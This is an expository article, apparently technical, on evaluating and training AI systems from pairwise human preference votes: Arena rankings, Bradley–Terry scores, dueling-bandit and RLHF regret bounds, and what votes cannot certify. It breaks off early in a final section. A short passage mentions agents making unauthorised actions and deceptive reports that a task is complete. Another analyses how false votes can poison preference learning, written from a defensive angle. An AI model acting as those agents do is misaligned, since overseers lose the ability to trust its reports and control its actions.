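# Using pairwise human preference comparisons to evaluate AI systems: what they can and cannot certify

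## What a pairwise comparison records and what certifying a system means

In a pairwise preference comparison, a person evaluates AI systems by looking at two outputs and picking the better one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a theory of comparative judgement in 1927, and in 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model now used for the best-known public ranking of chatbots. Developers also use these judgements to train language models, and buyers use the rankings to choose between them. Training a model, ranking it and certifying it depend on different conclusions, so a set of votes large enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

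### One vote

Suppose someone opens Arena, a free public website for comparing chatbots, and asks for an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. Two answers appear side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". According to Arena's *How It Works*, the visitor reads both, votes, and only then learns which models wrote them. A visitor who can't pick a winner can choose "tie" or "both are bad".

Suppose the visitor prefers A. The record contains the two models, the button the visitor chose, and a few details such as the time and the language of the prompt. It doesn't include how strongly the visitor preferred A or how good the better email was.

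*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a vote with a simple model that leaves out ties. The voter perceives a quality $q_a$ in answer A and $q_b$ in answer B, and has a threshold $r$ below which no answer is acceptable. If both answers fall below $r$, the voter rejects both. Otherwise the voter picks the one with the higher perceived quality. With a threshold of 0.3, two emails with perceived qualities of 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same vote as two with 0.5 and 0.4. A vote for A implies that at least one email reached the threshold, but only the voter knows what the threshold is.

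Most of the vocabulary for reasoning about such votes comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from feedback on their actions. A policy, such as a trained language model, is a rule for choosing outputs. A reward is a number for how good an output is, and the value of a policy is the average reward it earns. An absolute score, such as a mark out of ten or a pass, is an evaluator's estimate of the quality of one output on its own. A comparison ranks two outputs without scoring either one.

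Theorists often assume that voters respond to a hidden reward, only noisily. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, write this down for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgements. Their imaginary judge receives outputs $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ and prefers the first with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(\tau_1)-r(\tau_2)\big),$$

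where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the link function, the rule that turns a difference in quality into a probability of winning. Equal rewards give $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, a coin toss. A link that climbs gently describes judges who often miss small differences, and a steep one describes judges who seldom do.

### Why evaluators moved away from ratings

Ratings would be more informative than pairwise comparisons if people could give them consistently. Wang and colleagues point out that you can work out the winner from two absolute scores, but not the other way around.

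The case for comparisons is practical. Open-ended requests have no answer key, and Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the site under its first name, argued that a program can hardly grade the replies. That leaves human judges, who disagree about what a seven out of ten means. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the research paper on the same platform, explained that it uses comparisons because a crowd of strangers will not share a grading rubric, but each of them can say which of two answers is better.

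The standard that voters apply also changes over time. Chen and colleagues studied this using Arena models that are frozen, meaning the version never changes. They checked whether verdicts on the same pair shifted across 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among voters they could follow by network address, so a change in who was voting does not explain it. Yet in 2024, which supplied 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes had no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). That share was less stable in 2023, when it dropped by as much as 9.4 points over the first months, based on few votes and a small set of early models. The evidence that relative verdicts hold steady is therefore good for 2024 and much weaker for the period before it.

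The format has spread beyond chat. Programmers on Copilot Arena choose between code completions inside their editor, people on SciArena vote on long answers to scientific questions, and *DSArena* (2026) extends the voting to complete data-analysis reports.

### From votes to scores

A leaderboard needs a way to get from votes on pairs to a single order. The Bradley–Terry model provides one by giving each system a number $\xi$ and using the logistic function as the link:

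$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B)}}.$$

Under this formula, odds multiply. If A beats B two to one and B beats C three to one, then A must beat C six to one. This is a strong assumption about how people choose, but a convenient one, because it yields predictions for pairs that have never been compared.

Arena prints its scores on a scale borrowed from Elo, the rating system of chess, where the same curve has base 10:

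$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

A 400-point gap thus means odds of ten to one. Multiplying a Bradley–Terry number by $400/\ln 10$, about 174, and adding any constant converts it to this scale.

| Gap in points | Chance that the higher-rated system wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.91 |

Gaps that look large on a leaderboard reflect modest differences in votes. A system that trails by 100 points still wins 36 of every 100 battles, and one that leads by 10 points wins only slightly more than half. Only the gaps between scores have meaning, because adding 1,000 to every score leaves each win probability unchanged. Chiang and colleagues can therefore fix one model's score at zero without losing any information.

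### How Arena builds its ranking

Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, created the site as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and then Arena, which says the company behind it dates from 2025. The first ranking, in May 2023, covered nine models and used about 4,700 votes. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on its Text Arena, the board for everyday chat. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. By the formula above, a seven-point lead means Carbon would be expected to beat Argon 51% of the time.

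Arena leaves many votes out of its ranking. According to its *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count, and the site draws a new pair after each vote. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes don't count. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists other filters, including one for answers that reveal the model's identity and one for voters with statistically unusual behavior.

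According to the same log, Arena recently changed what counts as a battle. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and it has counted those votes since 12 May. Voters in these battles favoured the model on the left, and a model had an advantage if the earlier turns of the chat came from the same maker. To keep these biases out of the models' scores, Arena added a term for each to the Bradley–Terry fit, which is sensible but only corrects biases that someone has noticed.

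At first the site updated ratings as chess does. After each battle, a model's new rating was

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is the result, $E_A$ the result that the old ratings predicted and $K$ a step size. Ratings of this kind depend on the order in which the votes arrive. For a chess player who improves with practice that is a virtue; for a frozen model it is a nuisance. In December 2023 the research group that then ran the site switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) names more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals as the gain.

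Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure. The site more often shows pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. They then choose the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, weighting each vote by the inverse of the chance of drawing that pair so that pairs shown often do not dominate. They calculate confidence intervals with the "sandwich" formula, which remains valid even if people do not choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In that case, however, the intervals cover the scores of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, which may not reflect what people prefer in each pairing.

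The site could hardly work without a model like this. Its 427 systems form 90,951 possible pairs, which would get about 100 votes each if votes were spread evenly, but they are not. In Chen and colleagues' data, voters saw 2,231 of the 5,565 possible pairs of 106 frozen models.

The Bradley–Terry formula allows only a winner and a loser, so ties don't fit it well. Chen and colleagues count 18.7% of votes as ties and another 17.0% as "both are bad", so more than a third of votes named no winner. Chiang and colleagues let a voter's response take any value between 0 and 1, so a tie can count as half a win. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a repackaging of one of Arena's data releases, codes a tie as 0.5 and "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. From that coding alone, a researcher cannot tell whether the voter preferred the other answer or rejected both.

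Arena now prints each model's raw rank, which is its place in the order of scores, beside a rank spread, which runs from the best place the model could hold to the worst. The best place is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. The worst is one plus the number of rivals whose intervals reach above its lower end. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement that made the ranking code public, includes a sample table of ten models. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is second in the table, with 1,098 points and an interval from 1,082 to 1,114. One model lies wholly above that interval and five have intervals that reach past 1,082, so its true place among the ten could be anything from second to sixth.

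### Regret, near-optimal policies and two kinds of cost

A leaderboard ranks finished models. A developer in the middle of training has another problem, which is to search among policies that mostly do not exist yet, and needs a measure of how much quality the search gives up. Regret is that measure. Write $V(\pi)$ for the value of a policy $\pi$ and $V^*$ for the highest value available. If the system uses policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ over $T$ rounds, then

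$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^*-V(\pi_t)\big).$$

A system that spends 100 rounds on a policy worth 0.7 when one worth 0.8 was available has a regret of 10. Dividing regret by the number of rounds, $T$, gives the average shortfall per round, and a learning method works if that average shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The sum above is cardinal regret, which uses the value of one policy per round. If judges see two policies per round and the average of the two policies' values counts, the measure is dueling regret, which can differ from cardinal regret.

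A policy is $\epsilon$-optimal if its value is at least $V^*-\epsilon$. This concerns only the final policy, whereas regret also counts every poor choice made during learning. A laboratory that discards its early attempts can tolerate high regret, but a company that experiments on its customers should try to keep it low.

Learning also requires data, which Wang and colleagues measure in two ways. Sample complexity is the number of interactions a method needs with its environment, which for a chatbot is roughly the number of answers it has to generate. Query complexity is the number of human judgments the method needs. Computers can generate a million answers quickly, but around the start of 2024 Chatbot Arena received between 1,000 and 2,000 votes a day, so a million votes would have taken at least 500 days. Wang and colleagues propose a method that keeps a set of reward functions consistent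 with the human judgments so far and requires a new judgment only when those functions disagree about a new output.

### Four claims

To certify a system is to support a stated claim about it with a known bound on the chance of error, under explicit assumptions. For example, if the confidence intervals in Chiang and colleagues' ranking all hold at once with 95% probability, then with the same probability no model is ranked worse than its true rank. A model could still be ranked too high, so the one in first place may really be third. Ruling that out takes the opposite calculation, which they also describe.

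Most of what people conclude from preference votes comes down to one of four claims, in rising order of what they demand:

1. A beats B on this mix of prompts.
2. A is the best of the systems compared.
3. A learned policy is close to the best that its class allows.
4. A is good enough, or safe enough, in absolute terms.

An evaluator can show that A beats B with little more than enough votes comparing the two. The win rate is an average, and estimating it does not require the Bradley–Terry model. However, it depends on the set of prompts. On Arena's (2026) board for software and IT questions, which has 3,086,586 votes, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over second place was one point instead of seven. Winning more often also does not imply a higher average value. Suppose B's answers are always worth 0.5, while A's are worth 0.6 on six prompts out of ten and nothing on the other four. A judge who always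 picks the more valuable answer prefers A 60% of the time, yet A's average value is 0.36, compared with 0.5 for B.

Calling A the best of the systems compared is a claim about all its rivals at once. The confidence intervals must therefore all hold simultaneously, and A must rank first even in the worst position they allow. The evaluator must also define "best" for cases where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a single score per system cannot represent such a cycle.

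The claim that a learned policy is $\epsilon$-optimal, or close to the best in its class, compares it with policies that nobody has built or shown to a voter. Collecting more votes on finished models does not supply those comparisons. The claim therefore needs a theorem, which replaces the missing comparisons with assumptions about the link function and the possible rewards. Even an $\epsilon$-optimal policy will be poor if the best policy in its class is poor.

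Whether A is good enough is a different kind of question, so calling it the strongest of the four is slightly misleading. Being good enough for a job neither requires being the best system available nor follows from it. Votes between A and B measure the gap between them, but not how good either one is. The "both are bad" button gives some information about this, but each voter sets their own threshold for "bad", and that threshold changes over time. Arena has started to look beyond these votes for an answer. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* for 8 October 2026 introduces an Alignment Index, which scores AI agents on failures in real sessions, such as unauthorised actions and deceptive reports that a task is complete.

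## Regret guarantees from comparisons and from scores

Certifying that a learned policy is close to the best in its class requires a theorem. Most of the theorems below assume that each output has a hidden quality score and that a vote depends, through a link function, on the difference between the two outputs' scores. Under these assumptions, a learner can do almost as well with comparisons as with scores. The size of the gap depends mostly on the shape of the link function and on which pairs of outputs the judges compare.

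### Votes as rewards for an ordinary bandit

The simplest learning problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner picks one of several options each round and sees a score for it. Good algorithms for it have existed for decades. One of them, UCB (short for "upper confidence bound"), calculates the highest average score each option could plausibly have given the data so far, and picks the option for which this is highest. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In a dueling bandit, the learner instead picks two options and sees only which one the user prefers.

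Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, showed how to learn from comparisons using algorithms written for learning from scores. Their main results assume a linear link, meaning that an option worth $v$ beats one worth $u$ with probability $(1+v-u)/2$, where both values are between 0 and 1. They measure dueling regret, which is zero when a learner shows the best option twice, even though that comparison gives the learner no information because each copy wins with probability 1/2.

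Their first method, Doubler, runs in epochs of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on:

1. At the start of an epoch, reset the bandit algorithm and fix a list of opponents. In the first epoch the list holds one arbitrary option. Later it holds every option the algorithm chose in the previous epoch, repeats included.
2. In each round, draw the left option at random from the list and let the bandit algorithm choose the right one.
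3. Show the pair to the user. Give the bandit algorithm a reward of 1 if its option wins and 0 if it loses.

Doubler works because the list of opponents stays fixed during an epoch. If the opponents are worth 0.5 on average, an option worth 0.8 wins 65% of its duels and one worth 0.6 wins 55%. The gap between the two options is halved but their order is preserved, which is the kind of problem the bandit algorithm was designed for. If the opponents improved partway through the epoch, an option could start losing even though its own value hadn't changed.

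The regret is easy to add up. Let $B(T)$ be the most that the bandit algorithm can lose in $T$ rounds of its own game. In an epoch of $2^i$ rounds, the right-hand options add at most $B(2^i)$ to the regret. The left-hand options are copies from the previous epoch, shown for twice as many rounds, so they add at most $2B(2^{i-1})$. Each epoch's bound therefore enters the total about three times, once for the right side and twice for the copies:

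$$3B(2)+3B(4)+\dots+3B(2^k),$$

plus a little for the unfinished last epoch. A million rounds take 19 epochs. If $B$ grows like $\log T$, the sum has about $\log T$ terms of at most that size, and the total grows like $\log^2 T$. That is the extra logarithmic factor. If $B$ grows like $\sqrt T$, the last epochs dominate the sum and Doubler costs only a constant factor.

MultiSBM, the second method, avoids even the logarithm when the list of options is finite. It runs a separate copy of the bandit algorithm for each possible left option, and each round's right option becomes the next round's left option. As the copies learn to choose well, the best option soon appears on the left in most rounds, so its copy gets most of the data. Over long runs, the regret is of the same order as UCB's with real scores. Ailon and colleagues extend this result beyond the linear link, provided the win probabilities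 across different pairs are reasonably consistent with one another.

The third method, Sparring, sets two bandit algorithms against each other and rewards the winner. It has no proven regret bound for this setting, because each algorithm faces an opponent that keeps changing. But it did best in the experiments, with lower regret than the methods that have guarantees across 16 simulated scenarios of six options each. One scenario was based on win rates from a working search engine.

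In this setting, comparisons can't be much better than scores. A learner that receives scores can simulate a comparison by trying both options and picking the winner at random, with probabilities given by the link function. Any dueling algorithm can therefore be turned into an ordinary bandit algorithm with at most twice the regret, so the known lower bounds for bandits also apply to duels, up to that factor of two.

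### Asking people only when the answer is in doubt

Doubler needs a vote in every round, which is too much for a system that generates millions of outputs. Wang and colleagues have a remedy, the Preference-to-Reward interface, which sits between the judges and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that expects scores. The interface works as follows:

1. Generate one output $\tau_0$ with a random policy. It serves as the fixed reference in every later comparison.
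2. Start with a confidence set of reward functions, which must include the true one.
3. When the learning algorithm wants a score for an output $\tau$, reuse the earlier score if there is one.
4. Otherwise, work out how much better than $\tau_0$ each function in the set rates $\tau$. If all the answers lie within a small tolerance $2\epsilon_0$ of one another, return any of them without asking anybody.
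5. If they don't, ask for $m$ human comparisons of $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ and convert the share of wins into a difference in quality by running the link function backwards. With the logistic link, a 73% share means a difference of about 1.
6. Remove the reward functions that fit the human answers so far too badly, measured by their total squared error.

The resulting scores are all relative to $\tau_0$. This doesn't change which policy is best, because it subtracts the same number from every output's quality.

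Theorem 4 of Wang and colleagues bounds the number of human comparisons needed to find an $\epsilon$-optimal policy by

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Here $g(\epsilon)$ is the error in the scores that the learning algorithm can tolerate, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible quality differences. The letter $d$ stands for the eluder dimension, roughly the number of outputs in a row that can each still surprise someone who knows the quality of all the earlier ones. If quality is a weighted sum of 20 known features, $d$ is around 20. It enters the bound squared because about $d$ outputs trigger a question and the number of votes per question also grows with $d$. The learning algorithm generates no more outputs than it would with real scores.

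The bound doesn't grow with the number of outputs, as intended, but it can still be large. For a problem with 10 steps and 100 combinations of situation and action, the formulas give about $100{,}000/\epsilon^2$ training episodes and $1{,}000{,}000/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ human comparisons, leaving out constants and logarithms. That is more human comparisons than simulated episodes. The interface is useful when quality is simple and the environment is complicated. Wang and colleagues also modify the internals of one learning algorithm, which reduces the dependence on $d$ from cubic to linear but makes the number of comparisons also depend on how hard the environment is to learn.

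Step 5 is also difficult in practice. The proof requires $m$ independent answers about the same pair, and a person who sees the same two emails 500 times will mostly repeat the first answer. Using 500 different people solves this only if they all share one hidden score. Wang and colleagues express a similar doubt about their extension to rankings of several outputs, whose savings depend on a judge ranking repeated copies of the same items independently. They also need to know the link function, and they prove that the best policy can otherwise be impossible to identify.

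Theorists had already found that comparisons work with existing reinforcement learning methods. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, proved a regret bound for comparisons that depends on the eluder dimension, not on the number of possible situations. Almost the same algorithm works when the learner receives one piece of feedback on each whole episode instead of a comparison.

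### When both outputs count

The fixed reference is harmless if the judges are paid annotators. If they are customers, each question shows them one output from a random policy. Cardinal regret ignores that output, because it counts only the policy under training. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, therefore argue that a company experimenting on its users should look at dueling regret:

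$$\text{Regret}_D(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V^*-\frac{V(\pi_{1,t})+V(\pi_{2,t})}{2}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{1,t}$ and $\pi_{2,t}$ are the two policies compared in round $t$, and $V^*$ is again the highest value available. The sum stays small only if both policies are good.

There is a tempting shortcut. Treat each pair of policies as a single option, use the vote for the first policy as its score, and hand the problem to any algorithm that learns from scores. With three policies worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the algorithm faces these choices:

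| Pair on show | Margin of the first policy | Dueling regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The first policy wins the most votes when its margin is widest, so the algorithm settles on pairing the best policy with the worst. It then loses 0.4 in every round, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds, while its own scores look excellent. A better algorithm only reaches this pairing sooner. Kausik and colleagues prove that this happens with every algorithm that has sublinear regret in the pair game, unless all policies are equally good. Doubler avoids this problem because its bandit algorithm can't choose its opponent.

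Their working reduction changes how the learner picks the pair. The learner keeps a confidence set of models of the environment and the reward that fit the data. A policy is a candidate if it is the best under at least one of these models. The learner shows the two candidates whose difference in value is most uncertain, then updates the set.

In the example, all three policies start as candidates. Once the votes rule out every model in which the 0.1 policy is best, users never see it again. The learner then compares the 0.9 and 0.6 policies, incurring regret of 0.15 per round, until the votes rule out the 0.6 policy as best. After that, it shows the 0.9 policy on both sides and incurs no further regret.

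With suitable confidence sets, this method's dueling regret grows like $\sqrt T$, as cardinal regret does for the matching score-based method. Working with differences between outputs raises the eluder dimension by at most a factor of nine, if one halves the precision at which it is measured. The reduction uses the score-based algorithm's confidence sets, so it needs access to that algorithm's internals. It also searches over all policies and all plausible models, which takes far too much computation for a language model. I would therefore read it as a proof that low dueling regret is possible, not as a practical algorithm.

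A developer usually wants one final policy, which can be drawn at random from those used during learning. Its expected shortfall is the total regret divided by the number of rounds. Kausik and colleagues use this to turn both kinds of regret bound into a guarantee for a single policy.

### The slope of the link function

The $\alpha$ in the Preference-to-Reward bound looks like a technical detail, but it can decide whether the bound means anything. Inverting the link function magnifies every error in the win share by one over the slope. The logistic link is steepest for an even match and flattens out as one side becomes the clear favourite:

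| Largest quality difference | Win chance at that difference | Slope there | One over slope squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.0452 | 490 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.00665 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0000454 | 485 million |

Widening the quality range from 1 to 5 multiplies a bound that scales as $1/\alpha^2$ by about 870. Ranges this wide are not unusual. If a question has one correct answer, nearly everyone will prefer it to a wrong one, and under the Bradley–Terry model a near-certain win implies a large difference in quality.

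For the logistic link, though, a bound in $1/\alpha^2$ is too pessimistic, because votes on a lopsided pair also vary less, since almost all of them go the same way. With many votes on a single pair, the variance of the estimated quality difference is proportional to $1/\alpha$. Estimating a difference of 5 as precisely as a difference of 1 therefore takes about 30 times as many votes, rather than the 870 times that $1/\alpha^2$ would imply. The number of votes needed still grows exponentially with the quality difference, and at a difference of 10 it is impractically large.

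### Choosing a better opponent

A learner can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing which answers to compare. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 8 and 10 on the logistic scale. The better two beat the worst 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, so telling those two apart by comparing each with the worst would take tens of thousands of votes. A few dozen votes would be enough if they were compared directly, because the best answer beats the second-best 88% of the time.

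*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) turns an example of this kind into a lower bound for a learner that always compares its current policy with a fixed, weak reference policy. With probability at least 1/64, the learner's shortfall stays above 0.01 for a number of rounds that can grow exponentially with the quality range. Both constants are small, so the bound is a worst-case warning rather than a prediction of typical performance.

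Drawing both outputs from the current policy doesn't always help either. In another example by Li and Yan, one answer is worth 1 and two are worth 0. An existing algorithm, VPO, favours the two poor answers because there is little data on how they compare with the good one. It then keeps comparing the poor answers with each other, which doesn't provide that data. With a probability of at least 16%, it stays at least half a point below the optimum for exponentially many rounds.

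SE-POPO, the algorithm in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), keeps each opponent fixed for a while before replacing it, much as Doubler does. It starts with the original model as the opponent and trains a policy to beat it. Even a weak opponent is enough for the learner to improve on it by a constant amount. The new policy then becomes the opponent, and the process repeats about $R_{\max}$ times, where $R_{\max}$ is the width of the quality range. By then the opponent is close enough to the best policy for votes to be informative again. From that point, a policy's shortfall in quality is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate, with no exponential term.

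The resulting bound on the number of samples is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is now the number of features, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. It was the first bound for this setting to grow polynomially with the quality range. The seventh power is steep all the same. Leaving constants aside, $R^7$ is larger than $e^{2R}$ until $R$ reaches about 6.6, where the better answer already wins 99.9% of the time. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, although an appendix extends it to more general cases.

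Chen, Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model in place of human judges. After three rounds of training, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 73.0% for the best earlier exploration method and 72.4% for a method with no deliberate exploration. These gains are tiny compared with the difference between the theorems. A separate experiment on the choice of opponent showed a slightly clearer difference. Between the second and third rounds, the win rate against the original model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% when both outputs came from the current policy, and from 86.8% to 89.4% when one came from the original model.

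Li and Yan update the opponent in every round by comparing the current policy with the previous one. If the learner optimizes only for quality, their regret bound grows like $\sqrt T$ and at most like $R_{\max}^{3/2}$. Widening the range $R_{\max}$ from 1 to 5 therefore multiplies the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret by at most 125. The proof covers only a finite list of answers to a single prompt, so it does not establish this bound for chatbots.

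The most general result so far is from ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ for learning from comparisons of whole multi-step outputs, with broad classes of functions. For environments with a linear structure, $d$ features and $H$ steps, the bound is

$$\tilde O\!\left(dH\sqrt T\,\max\!\big(H^{3/2},\,1/\kappa\big)\right),$$

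where $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the problem. Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. As far as the growth with $T$ goes, they are right. The constant matters too, however. If $\kappa$ is the slope of the link function, as it often is in this literature, then a quality range of 5 gives $1/\kappa\approx150$, and this term dominates for any task with fewer than 28 steps.

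### Learning from votes already collected

All the methods so far can collect more comparisons. Many developers instead train on a fixed dataset of past votes, so they cannot fill gaps in the data.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study learning from comparisons when the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the weights that make the recorded votes most probable. With $n$ votes, the error in the weights shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, but only when measured along the directions in which the compared outputs differed. However large the dataset, there are cases where a policy that picks the output with the highest estimated reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 relative to the best policy.

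Suppose, for example, that the data contain thousands of votes on answers A and B, and a single vote on answer C, which C happened to win. Maximum likelihood may rate C highest because of that one vote, and more votes on A and B will not correct the mistake.

The remedy is pessimism, which means choosing the policy whose lowest plausible value is highest. A policy's lowest plausible value is the lowest that any plausible set of weights would give it. If A has an estimated value of 0.70 ± 0.02 and C has 0.80 ± 0.50, their lowest plausible values are 0.68 and 0.30, so the learner chooses A. Zhu and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the pessimistic policy shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided the data have enough coverage, meaning that the recorded comparisons varied the features that set the best policy's outputs apart.

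Coverage is hard to use for certification because it depends on the best policy, which nobody knows. The floor is more useful because the learner can calculate it from the data. If the learner measures values relative to an existing system, a positive floor certifies, with high probability, that the new policy is better than that system, provided the hidden score has the assumed form. The slope of the logistic curve matters here too, because the width of the plausible set grows like one over the slope at the largest reward the model allows.

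Some datasets contain rankings of several outputs instead of pairwise comparisons. The developers of InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, split each ranking into all its pairs and treated each pair as a separate vote. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, but fitting the whole ranking at once makes better use of the same data.

### Scores and comparisons together

A developer who can collect both kinds of feedback doesn't have to choose one for everything. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, study a learner that receives one score and one comparison in each round. They assume no link function, only that the option with the higher average score wins more than half the duels between any two. The learner's total regret is a weighted sum, with weight $w$ on the regret from scored options and $1-w$ on the regret from duels. For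 each inferior option $k$, let $\Delta^R_k$ be its gap in score to the best option, and let $\Delta^D_k$ be the amount by which the best option's win rate against it exceeds one half. Under a common assumption about which duels are most informative, the regret must grow at least in proportion to

$$\sum_{k}\min\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta^R_k},\ \frac{1-w}{\Delta^D_k}\right)\log T.$$

Suppose the two kinds of regret have equal weight and an option trails the best by 0.1 in score but loses 70% of its duels. Ruling it out adds $0.5/0.1=5$ units of regret with scores and $0.5/0.2=2.5$ with duels, so duels are better for this option. Scores may be better for another. Wang, Zeng and colleagues give an algorithm that identifies the better kind of feedback for each option and matches the lower bound up to a constant. If one kind of feedback carries no weight in the regret, the learner can explore with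 it without adding regret, and the total regret stops growing.

The usual argument for preferring comparisons to ratings is that people rate inconsistently. A theory can model this by assuming that ratings are biased and comparisons are not. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji and colleagues (2023) instead modelled both kinds of feedback with equally strong bias and uncertainty, and found no provable advantage for comparisons. The case for comparisons therefore depends on how noisy real judges are when rating and when comparing, which has to be measured by experiment.

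### Votes that someone has tampered with

The guarantees above allow for noisy judges, but most require the noise to follow the link function. A competitor who pays for false votes breaks this assumption. In the Preference-to-Reward interface, flipping 5% of the votes on a pair can shift the win share by five percentage points. Two equally good outputs then appear to differ by 0.2 on the logistic scale. The error is much larger for a lopsided pair because the link is flat there, so a true difference of 5 can shrink to 2.8. Collecting more votes doesn't help if the same share of them is false.

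A simple example gives a lower bound on the harm false votes can do to any learner. Suppose two options differ in value by 0.2, so that the better one wins 55% of the time under the logistic link. An attacker who turns one vote in 20 against the better option makes every duel even, so the learner cannot tell which option is better. Whatever pair it shows, its dueling regret is 0.1 a round when averaged over the two cases, one where the first option is better and one where the second is. An attacker with 1,000 false votes can keep this up for about 20,000 rounds and cause a regret of about 2,000 in at least one of the two cases. With a general link function of slope $\alpha$ near an even match, $C$ false votes can cause a regret of about $C/(2\alpha)$.

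Ailon and colleagues briefly consider a different adversary, who changes the options' true values from round to round. In that setting, regret must grow at least like $\sqrt{KT}$ with $K$ options, and Sparring can match the guarantees of bandit algorithms designed for such conditions. False votes are a separate problem because they change only the evidence about the options' values. Spread over a million rounds, the 1,000 false votes in the example add an average of 0.002 to the regret per round. An attacker who controls 5% of all votes can add 0.1 per round for as long as the voting continues.

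## What comparisons cannot reveal about absolute quality

Votes cannot establish how good the best available policy is, and none of the regret bounds include its quality. In some cases, votes cannot even identify which policy is best.

### The missing constant

Suppose A beats B with probability $\sigma(q_A-q_B)$, where $q$ is quality and $\sigma$ is the link function. Now raise the quality of every system by the same constant $c$:

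$$\begin{aligned}
P_{\text{new}}(A \text{ beats } B)&=\sigma\big((q_A+c)-(q_B+c)\big)\\
&=\sigma(q_A-q_B)=P_{\text{old}}(A \text{ beats } B).
\end{aligned}$$

Regret stays the same too, because the best policy and the policies in use all gain $c$. Two very different worlds can therefore look identical to a learner:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of A | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Quality of B | 0.90 | 0.10 |
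| Chance that A beats B (logistic link) | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Regret over 1,000 rounds, 100 of them with B | 5 | 5 |
| Average quality delivered | 0.945 | 0.145 |

Let quality be the share of requests that a system handles correctly, and suppose a buyer needs at least 0.8. The learner settles on A in both worlds with the same low regret, but A meets the buyer's requirement only in World 1.

No analysis of the votes alone can distinguish World 1, where A deserves to pass, from World 2, where it doesn't. The votes have the same distribution in both worlds, so any test that uses only votes must pass A equally often in each. If the test wrongly passes A at most 5% of the time in World 2, it also passes A at most 5% of the time in World 1, however many votes it uses.

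Knowing the range of possible quality helps a little. If quality must lie between 0 and 1, a system that leads a rival by 0.9 must have a quality of at least 0.9. But leads between serious competitors are usually small, and a lead of 0.05 shows only that the system's quality is at least 0.05.

Voters compare two answers to the same prompt, so their votes don't establish how scores for different prompts compare. This matters for reward models, which are trained on votes to predict a score for any answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the zero of such a score is arbitrary for each prompt. If a system's answer about tax scores 4 and its poem scores 1, that doesn't show the system is better at tax than at poetry.

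### Judges who never err

Wang and colleagues prove that votes can leave the best policy undetermined, even though adding the same constant to every policy's score does not change their order.

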